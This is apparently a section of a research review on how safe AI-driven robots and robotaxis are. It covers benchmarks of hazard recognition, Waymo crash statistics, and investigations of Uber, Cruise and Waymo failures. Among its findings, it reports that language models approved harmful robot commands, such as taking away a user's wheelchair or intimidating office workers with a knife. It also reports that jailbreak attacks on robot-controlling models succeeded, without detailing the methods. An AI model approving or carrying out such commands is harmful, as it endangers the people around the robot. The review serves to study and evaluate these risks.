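Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, describe an early planning method, SayCan, that makes the limit of such tests clear. It gives each possible action *a* the score

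*p*(*a* | *i*) × *p*(*c* | *s*, *a*).

The first factor is the probability, according to the language model, that the action is a valid way to follow the instruction *i*. The second is the probability that the robot can complete the action (*c*) from its current state *s*. In an invented example, the instruction is to clear the table, and the language model gives 0.6 to lifting the glass and 0.4 to lifting the napkin. If the robot succeeds with the glass 50% of the time and the napkin 95% of the time, the scores are 0.30 and 0.38, so the robot should lift the napkin first. A question test measures only the first factor. In their discrimination tests, Azeem and colleagues set the second factor to 1 for every action, which assumes the robot can complete any action.

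Even if the general-purpose model correctly chooses the glass, the VLA may reach for the place where the glass stood in its training recordings.

The questions can also contain shortcuts. If most kitchen pictures in a test show a lit stove, a model can answer "yes, the stove is on" without using the picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, therefore tried each question without its image and removed or rewrote those that a model could still answer.

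### The King's College London and Carnegie Mellon study

In November 2025, King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University announced that robots powered by popular AI models were unsafe for general-purpose use. The announcement was about the study by Azeem and colleagues, which tested language models with text prompts.

In one part of the study, the researchers changed a single detail of the prompt at a time. A prompt might describe a manufacturing robot that has to choose whether to place low, medium or high trust in a person, and the researchers compared the answers for different descriptions of the person. Models labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". A word with no bearing on the task had changed the decision, much as adding a source tag to a picture of a Ferrari once led an image classifier to label it a horse.

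In the other part, the models responded to harmful commands that the researchers had based partly on FBI reports of technology-based abuse. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon, reports that every model failed and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. Several also called it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife, though "feasible" is weaker evidence of approval because it can mean only that the robot is able to do it.

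The finding that every model failed also depends on a strict standard. A model fails whether it approves 1 harmful command in 100 or all 100. That standard makes sense for deciding whether a robot may work in someone's home, but it can't show whether models are improving.

Neither university's announcement names the models. Azeem and colleagues first published the study in June 2024, so the models they originally tested are now more than two years old, and the major developers have replaced theirs several times since. The newer evidence is mixed:

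- EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives Google's own figure for Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted 99.5% of attempts to talk it out of its safety rules.
- *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports attacks on GPT-6-series models, working through OpenAI's coding tool, that succeeded in 72% to 94% of cases without a single refusal.
- When Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, let six current models control robot arms, between 9% and 77% of runs were harmful or potentially harmful, depending on the model.

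The type of attack and task evidently matter a great deal. The finding about mobility aids may well be out of date, but the general concern still applies to current models.

The study doesn't show why the models approved these commands. A model might fail to predict what happens to someone who loses a wheelchair, or it might predict this correctly and comply anyway. Asking it separately about the consequences would help distinguish the two. Refusals are ambiguous too, because a model might refuse any command that contains the word "knife". One of Zhu and colleagues' tasks avoids this problem by telling the robot to put "the item on the left into the water on the right". The item is a phone, so the wording alone doesn't reveal the hazard.

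### Recognising hazards

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, a three-part Google DeepMind test of whether models notice physical danger. The first part has 319 written scenarios based on reports from American emergency departments, such as a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury and judge whether a proposed action would help. The second part has 287 generated video clips, and the model has to say, for example, when a robot could last have prevented an injury. The third part has 164 pictures, each with a statement of the robot's limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and the model has to point to objects that the robot can safely handle.

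In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. The best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate at recognising risks on video than in text, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate. In the third part of the test, models pointed to something the robot shouldn't touch in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often when the limit concerned the robot's gripper.

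The parts differ in format, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable. A plausible reason for the pattern is that the written questions are the easiest to answer by association. A model can link "child" and "pill" to "poisoning" without representing anything about what the pill does. Finding where a clamp should grip an object whose weight is off-centre takes more than such a link, and all three leading models chose an unsafe place.

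Hansen and Xu report that a newer model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In a related test, the model had to find a particular moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was 91.3% accurate and off by 0.96 seconds on average. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 48 cm in that time.

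Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it tests whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. These tasks are closer to what a robot's planner does. But as *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes, tests of timely responses still don't measure how long a real robot takes from start to finish. In ASIMOV-2.0, models only predict when to intervene in videos, and another test, RT-Safe, runs in simulation.

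In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared how well models recognize hazards with how well they respond to them. They placed hazards in simulated kitchens, such as a phone in the sink where the robot is about to wash a knife. One copy of a model judged whether the scene was dangerous. Another copy had to choose the robot's next step, and succeeded only if it dealt with the hazard straight away. Both copies worked from either the image alone or the image plus an accurate written description of the objects. The table gives the averages over six types of hazard.

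| Model | Named hazard, image only | Named hazard, with description | Corrected hazard, image only | Corrected hazard, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 39.5% | 60.8% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 35.1% | 57.2% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 41.5% | 77.9% | 20.4% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 92.5% | 33.1% | 60.1% |

The description raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's recognition by 40 points, so most of its misses came from not seeing the hazard properly. But even with the description, it corrected far fewer hazards than it could name. The scoring may explain some of this gap, since a model that planned to rescue the phone after washing the knife would fail. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the correct earlier actions at every step, which made the task easier than running a kitchen robot from start to finish.

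Food spoilage was an exception. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 named this hazard in only 5.6% of images but corrected it 93.5% of the time. Perhaps the correction was already part of the routine, as closing the refrigerator is part of getting milk. If so, the model got the right result by following a routine and could fail if that routine changed.

### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies got these wrong.

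Each question comes with three close variants. The top five models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

Independent errors alone could explain a drop of this size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time. The stricter score is still more useful for robotics, because a robot has to make many judgements in a row. With the same 97% accuracy, it would make 100 judgements without an error only about 5% of the time.

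That calculation is too pessimistic for ordinary scenes, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. The exam therefore measures how models do on known weak spots. Some models had a much lower consistent score, down to 18.6%. Jindal and colleagues also found that smaller, faster models, which robots often need to react in time, generally did worse on physical safety.

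Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. The exam tests little physics. Only 16 of the 544 questions are about things like gravity and whether hidden objects still exist, and another 8 are about cause and effect.

These errors don't fit either form of the claim about heuristics very well. Counting mugs isn't a rare situation, so the weak form wouldn't predict errors there. But the top five models gave at least one right answer in every group of questions, so they can do these tasks, though not reliably.

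Other errors persist when the question is repeated. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a test of what people grasp from a scene without thinking. One question shows a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all said no on all three tries. The models also all said that the chains on a horse-drawn plough hung slack, which were actually taut and pulling the load. A robot that made this mistake might try to unhook a loaded chain. These examples are hand-picked, so we can't infer from them how common such errors are, but they show that asking again, or asking a different company's model, won't always expose a mistake.

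### The argument from mathematical success

Kelly and colleagues contrast such failures with recent mathematics. Their examples include AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. AI also helped to prove the original Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. The objection is that mere collections of heuristics couldn't do this. Nobody had proved the hypothesis, so there was no proof to memorise, and a single step that is only usually right would make the proof invalid.

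This is strong evidence against the strong form of the claim as a general description of AI. A system that only matched surface cues would not complete a long, original argument. The system may use a great many heuristics, but a collection that reliably tracks which statements follow from others counts as a model of that part of mathematics.

However, a correct proof doesn't show that the system which found it is reliable. Suppose each attempt at a difficult step in a proof succeeds 1% of the time. If a proof checker rejects the failures, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one success. A robot that gets each action right 99% of the time has only a 0.7% chance of completing 500 actions without a mistake. Failed proof attempts can be discarded, but a robot's mistake can break something. A robot can check some plans in a simulator first, but a simulator can't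 certify that a glass won't slip, whereas a proof checker can certify that a proof is correct.

Mathematics also doesn't require perception. A theorem's statement defines its terms exactly, whereas a robot has to work out from a camera image whether the stove is on. This difference can matter a lot. In the simulated kitchens, a written description alone raised the share of hazards that Gemini 2.5 Pro named from about half to nearly all. A proof doesn't test whether a model can estimate weight or friction either, or predict what a spill will do to a power strip. Skill at other formal tasks doesn't guarantee physical safety. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a test of drone control in which models that were excellent at writing code often did poorly on physical safety.

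Reasoning ability does carry over to some extent. In the MESA tests, an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol coped with new kinds of objects much better than π<sub>0.5</sub> did. Jindal and colleagues also found that models violated fewer of a robot's limits when they had more time to reason. With just 200 examples, they trained a model to list every object in the picture, check each against the stated limit and then answer. The trained model violated limits less often than any of the leading models they tested, and its reasoning was half as long as before training. But this procedure depends on an accurate list, because a model that overlooks a phone in the sink won't check whether the phone is safe there.

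## Crash statistics from robotaxi fleets

Driverless taxis provide the strongest evidence that learned systems are not too brittle for the physical world. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. According to its September 2026 figures, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 82% fewer that caused any reported injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

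The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over this distance, and Waymo reports 55 fewer, which leaves about 3. If such crashes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's long-run average over the same distance is 0.6 to 8.8. The reduction could therefore be anywhere from 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right. For crashes with any injury, there are about 183 against an expected 1,024, and the same calculation gives a narrower range of 79% to 85%, so chance can't explain either reduction.

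The reduction also varies by type of crash:

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in most of those the Waymo car is probably the one in front.

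### The studies behind the figures

Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers and their collaborators. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises the main ones. A 2024 paper by Kusano and colleagues covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Their 2025 paper extended this to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction at intersections.

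Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. When the comparison was limited to people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

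The most useful outside analysis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Companies must report even minor driverless crashes to the federal government, but human drivers often don't report theirs to anyone. So the researchers read the description of every reported driverless crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

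By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer (confidence interval 60% to 75%), and injury crashes were 81% less frequent (68% to 89%). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. Crashes with cyclists were 19% more frequent, but that figure is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher.

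This analysis is only partly independent. Its crash descriptions and mileage come from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd helped Waymo researchers write a checklist of good practice for such studies. But Teoh and Kidd used a different human benchmark and decided for themselves which crashes to count.

### Possible biases

The choice of human benchmark strongly affects the comparison. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in all five areas, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles. The human rate it is compared with ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so most of the variation in the percentages comes from differences in the benchmark.

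Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to reflect where its cars drive. In an invented example, people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere. If 20% of their driving is downtown, their average is 2.8. If 70% of the robotaxis' driving is downtown, the robotaxis should be compared with a human rate of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. The adjustment is reasonable, but it considerably raises the benchmark for a fleet that drives mostly in dense areas.

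Teoh and colleagues instead used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, and found about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles driven by humans. Waymo's benchmark is five times as high. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and much of the rest probably comes from the difference in area. With the lower benchmark, Waymo still had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, based on only five crashes. The reduction there in all crashes that someone would report to the police was 35%.

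**Roads and weather.** Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and none of its five areas gets much snow. The figures therefore don't show how the cars would do on an icy country road. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data don't include it. This may bias the comparison against its cars, because driving late at night is riskier and 41% of their crashes in the IIHS sample happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes.

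**Unreported crashes.** Officials estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the reported number for human drivers by 0.68. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the number of serious crashes this way, which if anything makes its 95% figure too low. But it counts one of its own crashes as serious only if it can get a police report that confirms it. The expected total is 58, so each missing serious crash would lower the reduction by 1.7 percentage points if it were counted.

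**Empty cars.** A robotaxi often travels with nobody inside, so a crash can injure fewer people. Jang found no passengers in 52% of crashes involving driverless cars. In the sample used for comparison with human drivers, someone was injured in 14% of crashes with an empty robotaxi, 44% of those with an occupied one, and 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity. They can't explain why Waymo also has fewer crashes overall, or fewer in which an airbag inflates.

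When a Waymo car encounters something confusing, it can request information from remote staff. The crash rate therefore measures the cars and their support staff together. This makes little difference to a passenger, but it matters for the dispute about brittleness, since some of the strangest situations may have gone well only because a person helped.

Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage for download, and federal rules require it to report the crashes. The crash descriptions can still favour the company that writes them. Jang had a language model read the descriptions to determine which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model reached that conclusion in only 7 of them.

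None of these biases seems large enough to explain the whole gap, especially since the insurance claims and the IIHS analysis show a gap in the same direction. The exact percentage is much less certain.

### Safe driving and the two forms of the claim

The cars must have met very many unfamiliar combinations of traffic, light and road layout in 271 million miles. Waymo argues that pedestrians step out from behind parked cars and drivers run red lights regularly at this scale, and that its crash rate couldn't be so low if its cars handled these events badly. This is a good argument against the strong form of the claim, which predicts failures even in situations that seem ordinary to a person.

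Robotaxis could be safer than human drivers without understanding the road better. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A computer has none of these problems, so some of its advantage would remain even if its model of traffic were worse than an attentive person's.

Caution may also help keep the crash rate low. Jang found that in collisions between vehicles on crossing paths, the automated car was standing still 20% of the time, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars in the same position. Stopping when unsure is a rule of thumb that often works well on city streets. The crash rate therefore shows that the whole system works well in these cities, but not how much of that performance comes from a world model.

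### Other operators

No comparable figures exist for other American robotaxi companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Among the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, including those with a safety driver on board, 89 involved Waymo, 50 involved Cruise, 10 involved Zoox and 10 involved other companies. Without mileage, the other companies' counts can't be converted into crash rates.

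Some older evidence covers Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage reported to California regulators, about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise. Cruise had more crashes per mile in San Francisco than Waymo, so we can't assume that one company's good record will hold for another company's robotaxis.

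Jang's method doesn't require mileage data, because it compares the mix of crashes rather than their frequency. Among human drivers, every two-car rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck is 1. For driverless cars in the more severe crashes, the ratio was 0.12, or about one striking vehicle for every eight struck. Excluding the dominant operator, it was 0.14, but with so few crashes that the interval runs from 0 to 0.45. This suggests that other companies' cars also rarely run into the vehicle ahead. The ratio doesn't measure whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people, and a car that brakes abruptly would also have a low ratio because it causes others to hit it.

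### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are so rare that even a long record without one can prove little. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is then e<sup>−*rn*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the rate is

*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from the federal road safety agency, gives an estimated rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would need

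3 ÷ (1.02/100 million) ≈ 294 million miles

without a death. Death rates are usually lower in the first half of the year. The full-year rate for 2025 in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) is 1.10, which gives about 273 million miles.

Waymo's total mileage is now close to these numbers, but the company doesn't publish deaths as a separate category because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. A single death would raise the upper limit to about 4.7/*n* and the required distance to 465 million miles. The test is also hard to pass, since a fleet with half the national death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 294 million miles without a death.

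The IIHS data show how little a shorter record proves. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles studied, so the upper limit is 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of a clean record over the same distance. (This rate is higher than the national one partly because it counts each vehicle involved, so a crash between two cars counts twice. Measured against it, a fleet would need only about 136 million miles.)

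The formula also assumes the rate stays constant, but the software keeps changing. Waymo's total rose from 170.7 million miles in December 2025 to 271.3 million in June 2026, so more than a third of its miles came from those six months. At Waymo's pace of about 4 million miles a week, one version would have to run unchanged for almost 17 months to cover 294 million miles. A version that ran for six weeks would cover 24 million. Even if it had no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, about twelve times the national rate.

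Waymo pools crash data from all its software versions, a common practice in research on car safety features, and relies on separate pre-release tests to judge each new version. Pooling makes sense if an update changes little or improves the driving everywhere. But an update can improve average safety while making one rare situation more dangerous. As with D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers, versions with similar averages can still differ in such situations, so a good record for the old software is only indirect evidence about the new.

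### A good average can hide a systematic failure

Suppose human drivers would have 400 injury crashes in 100 million miles, and a robotaxi fleet has 70 in ordinary traffic over the same distance. Once every 10 million miles, the fleet also meets one unusual situation, such as a particular arrangement of temporary barriers. Its cars misread it and crash every time, whereas people crash there once in 100 times.

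| Over 100 million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| All injury crashes | 400 | 80 |
| Times they meet the unusual situation | 10 | 10 |
| Crashes in that situation | 0.1 | 10 |

The fleet has 80% fewer crashes than human drivers but is 100 times as dangerous in front of those barriers. The average hardly reveals this problem. Without the ten crashes at the barriers, the fleet would have had 70 crashes and the reduction would be 82.5%, but a count of 70 varies by about 8 from chance alone. Someone would have to read the individual reports to notice that ten of them describe the same kind of crash.

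The low average also depends on the situation staying rare. If the company expanded to a city where such barriers were 40 times as common, the same cars would have 400 crashes there per 100 million miles in addition to the ordinary 70, and would be more dangerous than human drivers overall.

Some systematic failures don't affect crash statistics. A car that passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed lane usually hits nobody, so it can repeat the mistake many times without crashing.

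## Reports of individual failures on the road

Failures that crash statistics miss can come to light through, for example, videos from school buses, recall filings and, after the worst crashes, formal inquiries. These records can describe what one car did second by second, but the same mistake can have different causes. If a car drives past a stopped school bus, its software may have learned to recognise school buses by a cue that this bus lacked. Alternatively, an engineer may have written a rule that sends the car on too early, the map may be wrong, or a person assisting the car remotely may have given it wrong information.

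Only the first of these causes is a learned shortcut. To confirm one, investigators would have to change the suspected cue and see whether the car behaves differently, as Pfungst did with Hans. Public records rarely include such a test, so the cause usually remains at least partly uncertain.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The software kept changing its label for her and its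 prediction of her path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
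| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its type. For example, it normally expected a vehicle to continue along its lane. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. Objects classified as unknown had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. The design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

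The car had enough time to stop. 3.9 seconds before the impact, it was 243 feet away and travelling at about 45 mph. Even within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking, it needed only about 140 feet to stop. But the software didn't detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid a collision within those limits. The software then delayed braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause needless hard braking. It then sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

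Uber relied on a human operator to step in and had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture.

The assumption that vehicles stay in their lanes is a heuristic, but it seems to have been designed into the software rather than learned from data. The unstable labels could have come from a learned classifier that had few examples of people pushing bicycles. But an uncertain label needn't have led to a crash if the software had kept track of how the object was moving. Any adequate model of a street should treat an object's movement as continuous even when its label changes. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions after a change of label.

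### The Cruise robotaxi

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal while the Cruise car and a Nissan were pulling away side by side. A machine-learning component predicted that she would be out of the Cruise car's lane in time, so the car sped up by 8 mph while she was still in the lane. She then stopped in front of the Nissan. The Cruise software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it didn't account for that possibility.

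The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which was no longer tracking her steadily. If the car had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, it would not have touched her. It sent its braking command about half a second too late.

After running the woman over, the car stopped for about a twentieth of a second and then started to pull over with her underneath. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose what to do after a collision partly from the location of the impact. It wrongly registered this one as a side impact, so it tried to move out of traffic. The car's own body hid much of the woman from its laser sensors. Koopman notes that a mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. The car eventually stopped because a wheel was slipping, not because it had detected a person.

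The case therefore involves a learned prediction, a procedure that engineers probably wrote by hand, a mapping error and the hit-and-run driver of the Nissan. We can't conclude that the learned component relied on a shortcut without knowing which cues led it to predict that the woman would be out of the way.

It does show a gap in the car's model of its surroundings. The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, and a camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her a few feet away. Once she disappeared from view, the car acted as though she had never been there. It lacked the kind of memory a car needs in Nayebi's example of the parked van.

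The case fits the weak form of the claim fairly well, because a person thrown into the car's path by another vehicle is a rare event. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent's view is that the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman disagrees, pointing out that a pedestrian stuck in a traffic lane, the Nissan hitting her and its hard braking were all warnings of danger.

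Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles, so even at the higher rate, the chance of one happening over that distance was only about 40%. At Waymo's current pace of about 4 million miles a week, the same flaw would cause such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks on average.

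Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and reported that, with the update, the car in the October collision would have stayed still after the impact. The update changed only how the software detects and responds to collisions. NHTSA had identified two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks, a problem this update didn't address.

### Waymo and school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus. It passed close to the children on one side and then passed the extended stop arm on the other. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars.

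NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the agency, gives an unusually specific explanation. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With this version, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo reported that the features had not caused this behaviour before.

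The remedy gave staying stopped priority over moving out of the way and included other improvements around school buses. Waymo had installed it on every affected car by November 17, 2025. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

If Waymo's explanation is right, the older software usually stayed stopped for school buses, and the failures came from combining new predictions with an existing feature. They would then be weaker evidence for the strong form of the claim, even though stopped school buses are common in American cities. The predictions were probably learned and the feature was probably hand-written, though the filing confirms neither. The filing also doesn't explain why the new predictions were wrong, so they could have depended on a shortcut.

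Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the update. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). By late January the district had counted 23 incidents, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall.

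The immediate cause of a later incident, on January 12, 2026, was instead a remote assistant's error. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

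The assistant made the immediate mistake, but the car's software accepted the answer while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause. A poor camera image, a misleading view of the bus or carelessness could explain the assistant's answer. The software also seems to have been unsure whether the signals were active, since it asked, so it may have had trouble recognising them. All of this could have happened without the fault that Waymo described in its recall.

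On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Opening a recall query does not mean that the agency has found the remedy inadequate.

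*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citations since March. This would be encouraging if it reflected how the cars behave, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Waymo on closed freeway lanes

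Waymo's cars have also driven into freeway lanes closed for construction, before and after a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one incident in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five more there on April 19, when cars drove past signs closing a ramp. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents.

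The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) dates Waymo's report June 12, and the company amended the report on July 2. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on June 25 and had updated them all by June 29.

According to Waymo's description of the defect, the cars may have failed to recognise a construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first problem could involve a learned shortcut, such as relying on a particular arrangement of signs or cones. In the second, a car might recognise the closure and still enter it because the software treats something in the open lane as a greater danger.

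The filing combines these explanations with "and/or" and doesn't say which applies to which car. It says the cars in Phoenix didn't recognise the closures. The work there was planned, so better map information might also have prevented those incidents. Waymo's remedy included better identification of planned work zones.

The problem continued after the update. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the documents for Waymo's next recall list eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. Nobody was hurt. In a separate incident on November 10, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

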